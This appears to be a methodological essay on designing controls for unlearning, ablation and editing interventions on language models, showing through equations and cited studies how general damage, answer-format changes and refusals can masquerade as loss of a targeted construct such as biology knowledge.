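# Control designs for interventions on AI models that affect more than their target

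## Why a drop in score after an intervention has several possible causes

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, and they usually treat a score as a measure of a broader ability or attribute, called the benchmark's construct, such as knowledge of biology or skill at deduction. A high score does not show that a benchmark measures its construct, because a model can also score well by ruling out implausible options or recalling answers that leaked into its training data.

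Researchers can test which exams depend on a construct, such as knowledge of biology, by weakening it in the model and seeing which scores fall. If an exam requires that knowledge, the weakened model should do worse on it.

Suppose a team takes a language model with downloadable parameters, uses a procedure to remove knowledge of biology from a copy, and gives both versions a 500-question multiple-choice biology exam. The original scores 70% and the altered copy 58%. The exam is the team's target benchmark, the one whose score should fall if the construct, here knowledge of biology, is weaker. The drop could mean that the exam measures this knowledge, but a copy that had kept all its biology could also have lost 12 points if the procedure had made it worse at reading long questions or at finishing an answer with a single letter.

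### Four ways to change a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Researchers can alter the weights in four main ways.

Unlearning trains the model further so that it loses a body of knowledge but keeps the rest. A typical method combines two objectives. The first makes the model worse at predicting texts about the unwanted subject, or scrambles its internal activity on those texts. The second penalises changes on a sample of ordinary text.

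Weight editing directly computes a change to a few blocks of a model's weights, often by solving an equation and without a training run. The aim is usually to make the model complete a single statement differently, such as one about what a certain gene does.

Weight ablation sets selected weights to zero, or removes whole components of the network, after earlier analysis has linked them to an ability.

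Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on new examples. To make a model worse at biology, a team might fine-tune it on biology questions with wrong answers. Unless the team freezes part of the network, fine-tuning may change any of its weights.

Each of these procedures changes the model's weights, not "knowledge of biology" directly. The team chooses the weights or the training texts as a proxy for that knowledge, but the model also uses the same weights for other tasks.

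### Surgical and fat-handed interventions

Causal inference has a standard account of what an experiment needs. *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies* (Scheines, 2005) represents the intervention as an extra variable in a causal graph, whose arrows stand for direct causation. For a simple experiment on X to show that X causes Y, the intervention must directly cause X, have no direct link to Y, and fully determine the probability distribution of X. A coin flip that alone determines which patients take a drug meets the last condition, because it overrides any other influence on whether they take it. If taking the drug is still associated with recovery, the drug affects recovery.

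Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) quote and examine a related definition, given by the philosopher James Woodward in 2003, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*. The most relevant clause of Woodward's definition here requires every causal path from the intervention to the outcome Y to run through X. An intervention that meets this requirement is surgical. A fat-handed intervention reaches the outcome along two or more different paths, a definition that Baumgartner and Gebharter credit to Scheines.

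An intervention on X can be fat-handed in two ways. If it also acts on Y directly, the flaw is, in Scheines's words, "fatal to causal inference". If it acts on Y through a third variable Z, the experimenter can still recover by measuring Z and checking whether X and Y remain associated when Z is held constant. A fat-handed intervention on a language model can therefore still be useful if the experimenter can measure the other variables it affects.

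Etievant and Viallon (2019), in *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?*, consider the effect of obesity at age 20 on cancer by age 50. A trial can't set obesity directly, but it can change people's diets. Diet may also affect cancer risk in ways that don't involve body weight, in which case the trial estimates the effect of the diet, which only partly captures the effect of obesity. Two diets that leave people equally lean may therefore lead to different cancer rates. Similarly, two unlearning methods could remove equal amounts of biology knowledge and still produce different drops on the exam.

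The target can be ambiguous too. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* uses the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which promotes it. Different mixtures can give the same total but different risks, so "change total cholesterol" could describe several different experiments. The notion of an ambiguous manipulation comes from Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. "Biology knowledge" may well combine different components in the same way. Unlearning virology and unlearning ecology both reduce it, but they may lower scores on a cell biology exam by different amounts.

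*Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions* (Eronen, 2020) argues that psychological interventions are likely to be "fat-handed", meaning they change several variables at once, and that researchers can hardly estimate how fat-handed a given intervention was because psychological measurement is difficult. Psychological interventions are also typically "soft", meaning they shift a variable without fixing its value. Most unlearning is presumably soft too, since it reduces the model's knowledge of a subject but seldom removes all of it.

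Softness alone is manageable because, as Scheines points out, a non-ideal intervention can still give the right answer by division when causes act linearly. Suppose the intervention lowers biology knowledge by α units and each unit is worth β points on the exam. The score falls by αβ, and dividing by α gives β. If the intervention also leaks, lowering the score by another δ points through some other path, dividing by α gives β + δ/α, which is too large. The error grows as α shrinks, so a weak intervention with ordinary side effects gives an especially poor estimate. With β = 0.5 and a leak of 3 points, unlearning that removes 10 units of knowledge gives an estimate of 0.8. Unlearning that removes only 2 units, with the same leak, gives 2.0, four times the true value.

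Experiments on language models are easier than experiments on people in one respect, because researchers can copy a model exactly, alter the copy and ask both the same questions. The two models differ only in the intervention, so it must have caused any drop in score beyond sampling noise, but the comparison alone does not show how.

### The paths from intervention to score

On the *knowledge path*, unlearning weakens the model's knowledge of biology, which lowers its exam score. The team had this path in mind, and it is the only one relevant to whether the exam measures its construct.

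On the *general-damage path*, unlearning weakens abilities that nearly every task needs, such as following a long question, keeping track of several facts or producing coherent text. The exam score falls because exams require those abilities. General ability is then the third variable Z, and the team can measure it with tests unrelated to biology.

On the *format path*, unlearning changes how the model answers. It may write a paragraph where the scoring program requires a letter, exceed the length limit, or refuse any question that mentions a virus. The program marks all of these as wrong, even if the model could have answered correctly in another form. Teams can check for this by counting refusals and unreadable answers, or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options.

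An intervention can lower scores by changing how a model answers rather than what it knows. If it garbles the format of the answers, scores will probably drop on many benchmarks at once, which looks like general damage. But some unlearning procedures could easily teach a model to refuse biology questions, which would lower its scores on biology benchmarks and not on others. From the scores alone, this looks the same as lost biology knowledge.

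A separate test to confirm that the copy has lost biology is a valuable manipulation check, but it does not rule out other causes of the lower exam score. Baumgartner and Gebharter make the underlying point about mechanisms and their parts. When a fat-handed intervention changes two things together, the pattern fits a model in which one depends on the other, but it fits a model in which both only respond to the intervention equally well. Lost biology and a lower exam score could therefore be two separate effects of one procedure.

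### How much interventions leak

An intervention can affect a model's performance on tasks far from its target. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) took four open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, and suppressed an internal signal associated with refusing harmful requests. They then tested the models on three sets of harmless problems: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and BBEH Mini (hard reasoning tasks). Scores fell in ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, typically by 5 to 30% in relative terms.

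Nobody believes that a mathematics competition measures the tendency to refuse, but a researcher who applied the rule "weaken the construct and see what falls" to these results would have to conclude that it does, at least in part.

How the intervention caused the damage is less clear. In most cases it also left more answers unfinished. In one variant, the share of unfinished outputs from GPT-OSS-20B, the largest of the four models, rose from 2.4% to about 40%. But the benchmark runs used the other variant, which raised that share only to 4.1%, and Yamaguchi and colleagues counted unfinished outputs on harmful prompts, not on the benchmarks. Unfinished answers probably contributed to the loss, but given these figures it would be surprising if they accounted for most of it.

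Earlier work had found that the same technique did negligible harm to the general ability of chat models that answer without extended reasoning. So an intervention can affect almost nothing beyond its target in one family of models and clearly affect more in another, which means each model needs its own check.

Image generators show a similar pattern. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen methods for making a text-to-image model forget a category such as "horse". None combined strong erasure with strong preservation of neighbouring categories such as "donkey". STEREO almost eliminated the targets, even when prompts only hinted at them, but scored 18 out of 100 for preserving neighbours. SEOT scored 85 on preservation, but prompts that hinted at the target still produced it about a quarter of the time. STEREO's side effects also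 grew with the overlap between the model's internal representations of the target and its neighbours. Preservation was about 32 when the target was "castle", which overlaps little with other categories, and below 2 when it was "dog".

Wang and colleagues conclude that the overlap makes some damage unavoidable, whatever the method, and they derive a lower bound on that damage under assumptions about how smoothly the model's output depends on its internal activity. Their evidence comes only from image models, and language models may behave differently. If the finding carries over, unlearning biology should hurt performance in chemistry and medicine more than in history.

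### An equation for the drop

The paths fit into a short equation. Let *i* stand for an intervention and *j* for a benchmark:

D_ij = s_ij + g_i × v_j + error

D_ij is the drop on benchmark *j* after intervention *i*, in percentage points. The specific effect, s_ij, is the part of the drop that comes through the intended construct. The general damage, g_i, is the loss of performance that the intervention causes across tasks, whatever its aim. The vulnerability, v_j, is how far benchmark *j* falls for each unit of general damage. If we define one unit as the damage that lowers an average benchmark by one point, an average benchmark has a vulnerability of 1. A fragile benchmark, perhaps with long questions and many steps of reasoning, might have a vulnerability of 3 or 4. The error term covers chance variation. For example, a score of 58% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points.

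In the running example the team knows one number, D = 12. Setting the error aside, all of the following invented cases fit it.

| Specific effect (s) | General damage (g) | Vulnerability (v) | g × v | Drop (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 12 |

A specific effect of 12 means the whole drop in score came from lost biology, and a specific effect of 0 means none of it did. In three of the cases the general damage is 3, but the specific effect is 9, 6 or 0, depending on how vulnerable the exam is to that damage. A team could not tell those three cases apart even if it had measured the general damage exactly.

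More data of the same kind would not help by itself, because each new pair of intervention and benchmark adds one observed drop and one unknown specific effect, and g and v are also unknown. Researchers can make progress only by assuming that some specific effects are zero, for instance that unlearning biology has no specific effect on a history exam, or by finding an intervention that does almost no general damage.

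The equation adds the two effects together, which is only approximately right. If lost knowledge alone would spoil 10% of the answers that were correct before, and general damage alone another 10%, together they spoil 19% if they act independently, because both spoil some of the same answers. At 50% each, the combined loss is 75%, whereas addition gives 100%. Etievant and Viallon attach a similar condition to their result. In simple models, in particular those where diet and obesity do not interact, the effect of obesity matches the part of the diet's effect that passes through obesity. The equation also treats general damage as a single quantity. It has no separate term for harm that falls mainly on neighbouring subjects, or for a refusal habit confined to biology, so an analyst who is not looking for such harm will probably count it as a specific effect.

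Four designs supply the missing information. The first makes an equally large change that is either random or aimed at another subject. The specific effect is then absent, so the drop in the biology exam score estimates g × v for that exam. The second runs each intervention at several strengths and compares them at equal general damage, which makes g the same on both sides of the comparison. The third uses benchmarks from families that do not need biology to measure how much of the drop is common to all tasks, which the team can then subtract in a difference-in-differences. The fourth uses a cleaner intervention to reduce g itself, ideally until g × v is too small to matter.

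## Comparing with an equally large change aimed elsewhere

The biology team's model scored 12 points lower on the exam after the intervention, but any change of that size might have lowered the score as much. To test this, the team can run a control intervention, which alters a second copy of the model just as heavily without aiming at biology, and then give that copy the same exam. Under this design, only the part of the 12-point drop that exceeds the second copy's loss counts as a specific effect.

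The main argument for this rule is that the exam is the same on both sides. The target intervention *t* lowers exam *j* by s_tj + g_t × v_j. The control intervention *c* has no specific effect, so it lowers the exam by g_c × v_j. The difference, leaving out chance error, is:

D_tj − D_cj = s_tj + (g_t − g_c) × v_j

If the two interventions do equal general damage, the last term is zero and only the specific effect remains. The team doesn't have to measure how vulnerable the exam is to that damage, because long questions or an awkward answer format affect both copies equally. It also doesn't need to work out which other benchmarks depend on biology.

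If the two interventions do unequal general damage, the comparison can badly misestimate the specific effect. Suppose the target copy loses 12 points on the exam and the control copy loses 6, so the team attributes the other 6 to lost biology. If each unit of general damage lowers the exam score by 3 points, and the target intervention did 3 units of damage against the control's 2, then general damage explains 9 of the 12 points and the true specific effect is only 3. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how the team defines "equally large".

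### What each control keeps equal

One kind of control adds random numbers to the network's weights. In each layer, the experimenter scales these numbers so that their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) equals that of the targeted change. Some layers are more sensitive than others, so if she matched only the total norm, the random change could fall mostly in layers where it does little harm.

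The usual control for ablation removes the same number of units (the values a layer passes on) or weights, chosen at random. But the random units may be less active than the targeted ones, or sit in less important parts of the network.

In the third control, the model is trained to unlearn an unrelated subject. If the team used 5,000 biology texts and 200 training steps, it would use 5,000 history texts and 200 steps for the control, with the same algorithm, learning rate and sample of ordinary text for preserving the model's other abilities.

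| Control | What stays equal | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Random weight change | Norm of the change in every layer | Direction of the change, general damage |
| Ablation of random weights or units | Number removed | Their size, activity and position, general damage |
| Unlearning an unrelated subject | Algorithm, amount of data, training steps | Norm of the change, general damage |

None of the three guarantees equal general damage, which is the quantity that the subtraction requires.

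### How many control runs are enough

A single control run could do unusually little harm by luck. With K control runs, the team can count how many lower the exam score at least as much as the target intervention does. Call that number b. The p-value is then:

p = (1 + b) / (K + 1)

If the target run were another draw from the same pool as the K controls, each of the K + 1 runs would be equally likely to show the largest drop, so the target run would come first with probability 1/(K + 1). The 1 in the numerator counts the target run itself, so the p-value can never be zero.

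To reach the usual threshold of 0.05, the team needs at least 19 control runs, and the target run must do more harm than every one of them, which gives p = 1/20. If one control does as much harm as the target run, p rises to 2/20, or 0.10. With 39 controls, one can do as much harm and p is still 2/40, or 0.05. With three controls, p cannot fall below 0.25, however large the gap between the target run and the controls.

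The test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but its result depends heavily on which pool the controls come from. If the team makes the model unlearn history 19 times with different random seeds, the test shows whether biology differs from history. If the model unlearns 19 different subjects instead, the test shows whether biology stands out among subjects, which is closer to what the team wants to know. With 19 random weight changes, a low p-value shows only that the biology intervention isn't a typical random change, which would be true of almost any trained change, whatever its subject.

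### Random vectors in task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) made early and clear use of a random control in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They were testing an editing method, not the validity of a benchmark, but they faced the same question of whether a drop was specific.

Task arithmetic involves fine-tuning a model on a task and subtracting the original weights from the new ones. The result is a task vector τ, a list of how much each weight changed. Adding λτ to the original weights, where λ is a scaling factor, makes the model better at the task. Subtracting λτ should make the model worse at that task without affecting its other abilities.

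Ilharco and colleagues tried this on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Their eight target tasks included recognising cars, traffic signs and digits, and the control task was ImageNet, a broad collection of photographs. They compared the negated task vector with a random vector of the same norm in every layer, and with gradient ascent, which trains the model to make more errors on the target task. The largest model, ViT-L/14, gave these average accuracies in per cent (the drops follow by subtraction):

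| Version of the model | Target accuracy | Control accuracy | Target drop | Control drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 75.5 | | |
| Random vector | 60.9 | 72.9 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Negated task vector | 19.0 | 72.9 | 45.8 | 2.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.93 | 16.3 | 60.9 | 59.2 |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the target tasks the most, by 60.9 points, but it also lowered ImageNet accuracy by 59.2 points, so the target drop could be almost entirely general damage. The negated task vector lowered target accuracy by 45.8 points and the random vector lowered it by 3.9, while both left ImageNet accuracy at 72.9. Subtracting the random vector's drop from the negated task vector's gives a specific effect of about 42 points.

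The results for single tasks show why the control has to be tested on the same task as the intervention. The negated vectors lowered accuracy by 51.9 points on SVHN, a set of photographed digits, and by 51.3 on RESISC45, a set of satellite images. Random vectors lowered it by 11.5 points on SVHN but only 0.2 on RESISC45, with almost the same loss on ImageNet. Subtracting the random-vector losses leaves specific effects of about 40 points on SVHN and 51 on RESISC45. The SVHN figure is probably too low, because accuracy there had already fallen below the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits and could hardly fall further.

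Ilharco and colleagues seem to have drawn one random vector per task, so the rank test can't give a p-value below 0.5 for any single task. But the negated vector did more harm than the random one on all eight tasks. If the tasks were independent, that would happen by chance one time in 256.

The experiment is probably closer to a comparison at equal damage than at equal norm, which makes it stronger evidence for a specific effect. They tried values of the scaling factor λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the highest one at which the model retained at least 95% of its original ImageNet accuracy, which for ViT-L/14 meant at least 71.7%. They built the random vector with the same norm as the task vector and then used it "in the same way", which suggests that it received its own λ under the same rule. If so, the two changes may have had different norms after scaling, and their identical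 ImageNet accuracy of 72.9% is partly a result of how λ was chosen.

The match was looser in the smallest CLIP model. For two of the eight tasks, the random vector left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 63.4%, while the negated task vectors lowered it by 2 to 3 points. Gradient ascent didn't have to meet the 95% limit in the main comparison, and when Ilharco and colleagues scaled it down, it gave better trade-offs than negation. Its poor results in the table therefore reflect the size of the change more than its direction.

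*Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) lists later work that negates task vectors to remove toxicity and untruthfulness, or to reduce social bias and hallucinations (statements that a model makes up).

### Why equal norm is not equal damage

In another of the same paper's tests, the random control did not work as a control. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model, on toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting task vector. They measured what share of 1,000 texts written by the model were toxic, and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

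The original model produced toxic text 4.8% of the time and had a perplexity of 16.4. The negated vector changed these figures to 0.8% and 16.9, while the random vector left them unchanged.

Only the targeted vector affected toxicity, but it was also the only one that did measurable damage. In the equation, g_c is about zero, so the subtraction leaves essentially all of g_t × v_j in the estimate. The experiment doesn't test how toxicity would change if an unrelated intervention worsened perplexity by half a point.

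General damage to a model can lower this score. Gradient ascent reduced the share of toxic texts to 0%, but it left the model with a perplexity above 10 billion and unable to write anything sensible.

In the smallest GPT-2, the two changes happened to do equal damage, with a perplexity of 25.3 after each. Out of 1,000 texts, 32 were toxic with the random vector and 25 with the negated vector, a gap that chance could easily produce. The effect in GPT-2 Large is much bigger, 48 toxic texts against 8. Half a point of perplexity seems unlikely to explain all of it, though the random control adds little to that judgement.

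Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, give a formula that helps to explain why a random vector does so little. For a small change τ to the weights θ, the model's output on an input x is approximately:

f(x; θ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ) + τᵀJ(x)

J(x) is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. The second term is the sum of each weight's change times its sensitivity. It is large when τ lines up with the gradient and zero when the two are at right angles, however long τ is. Liu and colleagues say that one task's vector does not affect another task when this term is zero on all the other task's inputs.

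In a model with d weights, the cosine of the angle between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d, or 1/10,000 for 100 million weights. Training moves the weights along gradients, so a trained change will usually affect the output far more than a random change of the same norm. This argument holds only for small changes, and the random vectors in CLIP did lower performance by a few points, but it gives good reason to expect a random control to understate general damage.

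Counting weights has a similar problem. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) zeroed the weights that matter most for an ability and measured which benchmark scores fell. For two abilities, they compared two versions of this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One zeroed the top 1.024% of weights in the MLP layers, which process each word position separately. The other zeroed the top 1.024% of weights in the whole model, including the attention layers, which carry information between positions. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and NQ-Open (factual questions).

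| Ability ablated | GSM8K, MLP only | GSM8K, all weights | NQ-Open, MLP only | NQ-Open, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 77.3 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| Contextual recall | 73.5 | 10.2 | 12.0 | 3.7 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 74.2 | 9.0 | 13.6 | 1.6 |

Ablating contextual recall in the MLP layers lowered the GSM8K score by about 4 points, while ablating the same percentage of all weights lowered it by about 67. The second loss was about 18 times as large, although the ablation removed only about 1.4 times as many weights, since MLP layers hold roughly 70% of the weights in this model. Kim and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the attention layers, which the model needs to keep a text coherent. The copies with damaged attention did produce repetitive nonsense.

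A control that matches only the percentage of weights could therefore be far too weak or far too strong, depending on where the weights are. At a minimum, the random weights should come from the same layers and kinds of component as the targeted ones.

Kim and colleagues chose MLP-only ablation because it did less collateral damage, but their main analysis includes no ablation of random weights, so it is hard to tell how much of a 4-point drop on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, reflects the loss of the targeted ability. Ablating quantitative reasoning lowered the GSM8K score by 3.1 points, slightly less than the 3.8-point drop from ablating contextual recall. With contextual recall as the off-target control, these results show no effect specific to quantitative reasoning.

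### Random units and the language network

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more extensive tests with same-count controls. The researchers borrowed a method neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and labelled the units that responded most strongly to sentences over non-words as its "language units". They then ablated between 0.125% and 1% of all units, starting with the most selective, and compared the result with ablating the same number of units drawn at random from the rest.

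In a model with 131,072 units, such as Llama-3-8B, the smallest of these ablations removes only about 164. Averaged over ten models and three sets of language tests, it had an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations of the scores, compared with 0.1 for ablating the same number of random units. When 1% of units were ablated at random, most of the five models shown still completed "The quick brown fox" correctly. When the ablated 1% were language units, one of the five wrote "fool" repeatedly.

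AlKhamissi and colleagues used three random draws per model, so the p-value of a rank test on a single model can't go below 0.25. Ten models together give much stronger evidence. If ablating the language units did the most harm in every model, and the models were independent, the probability of that pattern arising by chance would be less than one in a million. The control can also give a negative result. When the researchers looked for units specialised in reasoning or in social understanding, ablating those units did clearly more harm than random ablation in only three and four of the ten models, respectively.

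*The LLM Language Network* bases part of its evidence on the ablated models' failure at language tasks. The main criticism comes from *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), which argues that the ablation of outlier neurons could explain such results just as well. Outliers are units with unusually large activity, and a model may need them for almost anything it does. A method that ranks units by a difference in activity is likely to select many of them, while a random draw of 164 units from 131,072 will usually miss them. The ranked ablation would then do much more damage than the random one, even though both remove the same number of units.

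The objection to the control seems right, though it doesn't prove that outliers caused the effect. Output like "fool fool fool" would be expected from either a general breakdown or a loss of language. A better control would draw units that are as active as the language units but don't respond more strongly to sentences than to non-words. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) adds a comparison with the least active units, but this doesn't help, because those units are even less likely than random ones to include outliers.

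Random units have been a weak control in other experiments too. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) compared neurons that seemed important for recognising parts of speech with random ones. Ablating the important neurons distorted 46.3% of the results for verbs, against 4.5% for random neurons, and 59.2% against 4.1% for adjectives. Gaps this large show that the chosen neurons matter for something, but not that they matter mainly for grammar.

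The gap between targeted and random ablations also depends on how many units are removed. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested units that respond to grammatical agreement, such as a plural verb after a plural noun, on a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs. Ablating the top 0.5% of units had an average effect of 5.34%, more than five times the 0.97% for random units. At 5% of units, the figures were 15.17% and 12.72%, a ratio of only 1.2. When many units are removed, even a random selection will include much of what the model needs. A researcher who tested only the 5% ablation could have concluded that the targeted units mattered little more than random ones. The experiment used four random draws, so neither comparison could reach 0.05 in a rank test on its own.

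### A random location is not an unrelated subject

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) shows why the ablation design, which applies the same procedure to a random part of the network, would be a poor control for a benchmark study of unlearning.

One study examined localised unlearning, which means looking for the weights that store the unwanted knowledge and updating only those. Two models had to forget 10% of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. The researchers used three published localisation methods to select 10% of the relevant weight vectors in each model. As a control, they ran the same unlearning on a random 10%.

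The random selection did better than all three methods in both models. One of the measures, MU95, compares how well models have forgotten when their general usefulness has fallen to 95% of the original, so general damage is roughly constant. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the random selection scored −14.87 and the three methods scored between −15.97 and −16.84, where values closer to zero are better.

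Perhaps the methods had simply picked the wrong weights. To check, Lee and colleagues created a case in which they knew the right answer:

1. They trained a model on the material to be kept, using all its weights.
2. They chose a random 10% of the weight vectors and taught the model the remaining facts by updating only those.
3. They unlearned these facts twice, once by updating the vectors that stored them and once by updating a different random 10%.

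Knowing the true location made no reliable difference. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, none of the 16 comparisons had a p-value below 0.3. Five random seeds for each may have been too few to detect a small advantage, but the average scores were close, and in several cases the wrong location did slightly better. In another test, the researchers trained the wrong location directly to restore the internal activity of a model that had never learned the facts, and it could do this about as well as the right location.

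Changing where an unlearning update is applied doesn't change what the model forgets, because the training texts and objective determine that. If the biology team ran its biology unlearning on randomly chosen weights, that copy of the model would probably lose its biology knowledge too and score badly on the exam. Subtracting its drop in score would remove the specific effect the team wants to measure along with the general damage, so the control has to unlearn something other than biology.

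This differs from random ablation, where only the choice of weights gives the intervention a target. The result also comes from a somewhat artificial setting, because models normally learn facts by updating all their weights at once. Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result carries over. *LACUNA* (2026) provides a newer testbed of the same kind. It fixes in advance which individual weights will store a piece of knowledge, so researchers can test localisation methods against a known answer.

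### Controls from real off-target updates

The best reply to the objection about norms is to draw the controls from real updates instead of random changes. Unlearning history with the same algorithm also moves the weights along gradients that come from text, disturbs the model's command of ordinary language, and may well garble the answer format in the same way. The history copy is therefore a much fairer comparison for the biology copy than a copy with random noise in its weights.

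*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit of 17 language models, used this design for ablation. It identified neurons that seemed selective for Chinese and others that seemed selective for English, ablated the top fraction of each, and measured how well the model still predicted sentences in both languages, so each ablation served as the control for the other.

Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models. On its own, this could mean that Chinese is more fragile. Ablating the English neurons, as a comparison, gave a much weaker result. In 12 of the models, it did not hurt English detectably more than Chinese. Adding up the extra harm that each ablation did to its own language still gave a clearly positive total in every model. This sum cancels any difference in fragility between the languages, provided that both ablations do equal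 general damage. The Chinese result alone suggests a neat separation between the languages, which the full comparison only partly supports. The asymmetry between the languages also reversed when the researchers used another method to rank the neurons.

An off-target control can bias the estimate if its subject is too close to the target or too far from it. Unlearning chemistry probably removes some biology, so subtracting its effect on the exam also subtracts part of the effect of losing biology, which then looks too small. Unlearning a distant subject such as medieval history avoids this, but it may spare scientific vocabulary and reasoning that biology unlearning damages, making the biology effect look too large. Using several subjects at different distances would at least show how much the estimate depends on the choice of subject.

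Similarity between subjects can be partly measured. In Ilharco and colleagues' experiments, task vectors for different tasks were mostly nearly at right angles to one another. The main exceptions were related tasks, such as the three that involve digits and the two that use satellite images. A team could check its control subjects this way before using them, although two updates at right angles can still affect scores on the same exam.

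Equal numbers of texts and steps don't guarantee equal damage either. Biology, like "dog" in the image-model experiments by Wang and colleagues, might be more entangled with the rest of a model's knowledge than the average control subject is. Researchers can estimate this by unlearning many concepts in turn and tabulating the effect of each on all the others. *I-CARE* (2026) sets out a common format for such tables in image models. In a similar table for language models, the biology exam's losses under all the off-target interventions would form the pool needed for the rank test.

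Even if the team chooses the subjects perfectly, the comparison won't cancel out a habit of refusing biology questions, because history unlearning will presumably teach the model to refuse history questions instead. The history copy will then answer the biology exam normally, and the full effect of the biology copy's refusals will be mistaken for lost knowledge unless the team counts refusals separately.

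The alternative is to define "equally large" by the damage itself and adjust each intervention until it does the same damage on a control benchmark, as the 95% rule did for CLIP. This addresses the unequal g directly, and it also works for random changes if the experimenter can make them long enough. However, the experimenter must then choose which benchmark should measure the damage. For a claim about an exam, the most persuasive control would combine both approaches by using real unlearning of other subjects, at a strength that does as much general damage as the biology unlearning did. Matching only the norm or the count is too weak a standard, since the interventions can still differ greatly in damage.

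### Off-target unlearning and claims about benchmarks

No published study seems to have used unlearning of unrelated subjects as a control for a claim about what a benchmark measures. This is hard to confirm, because such a control could easily be in the appendix of a paper on another topic. The closest examples each lack one part of the design.

*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) uses unlearning to remove one step of a model's written reasoning from its weights, then checks whether the model still gives the same answer. The researchers verify that the step has become less probable, and they test the altered model on unrelated questions of the same type and on MMLU, a broad exam. These control benchmarks show whether the intervention did harm elsewhere, but not whether unlearning an irrelevant step would have changed the answer just as often.

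*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a test of scientific discovery. A model would unlearn a known result and everything that leads to it, then try to derive the result again from basic axioms and tools. A proof checker or hidden test suite would judge the attempt. Success would be evidence that the model can construct knowledge and not just recall it. Failure would be ambiguous, because the model might lack that ability or the unlearning might have damaged its ability to prove anything. Setting the same task after unlearning an unrelated theorem of similar difficulty instead would help to separate these explanations.

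Kim and colleagues use ablation to support claims about benchmarks. Their ten ablations, one for each ability, could serve as off-target controls for one another. That would give nine controls per ability and a lowest possible p-value of 0.1, so they would need at least ten more to reach 0.05. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle for models of this size. Kim and colleagues found the weights for one ability in about 25 minutes on eight graphics processors and zeroed them in about 5 minutes on one. At that rate, 19 control ablations would take less than ten hours, not counting the time to run the benchmarks.

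## Comparing at equal general damage across intervention strengths

The biology team stopped its unlearning after 200 training steps, when the exam score had fallen by 12 points. After 100 steps, the score might have fallen by only 5 points. After 400, it might have fallen by 40, and the copy might barely have been able to finish a sentence. The team had no reason based on biology or the exam to stop at 200 steps, so the size of the drop is partly arbitrary. Comparisons between interventions have the same weakness. One unlearning method may look more selective than another only because its default setting is gentler.

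The remedy is to test each intervention across its whole range of strengths, or doses. This produces a series of copies of the model, from almost unchanged to ruined, and the intervention's selectivity is a property of the whole series. Researchers can then compare two interventions fairly at the doses where they do equal general damage.

In the equation for the drop, the specific effect and the general damage both depend on the dose *d*:

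D_tj(d) = s_tj(d) + g_t(d) × v_j

The team therefore chooses the two doses so that biology unlearning and history unlearning do equal general damage. In the earlier example of unequal damage, it would strengthen the control unlearning from 2 units of damage to 3. The control copy would then lose 9 points instead of 6, and the difference from the biology copy's 12 would give the true specific effect of 3. With several doses the team gets a curve, as in these invented figures:

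| General damage | Exam drop, history unlearning | Exam drop, biology unlearning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 15 | 3 |

The difference stops growing at 3 points, perhaps because the copy has little biology knowledge left to lose, while general damage keeps lowering the score. A model trained from the start on data without biology is the natural upper limit on intervention strength.

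### Ways to vary the dose

Scaling the change in the weights, as Ilharco and colleagues did with the coefficient λ, is the way to vary an intervention's strength that takes the least compute. The team can then test as many strengths as it wants after one training run.

Mixing the weights of the original and unlearned models gives the same result. If θ_ref stands for the original weights and θ for the unlearned ones, the mixture is:

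(1 − α)θ_ref + αθ = θ_ref + α(θ − θ_ref)

The right-hand side shows that the mixing weight α is simply a scaling factor between 0 and 1.

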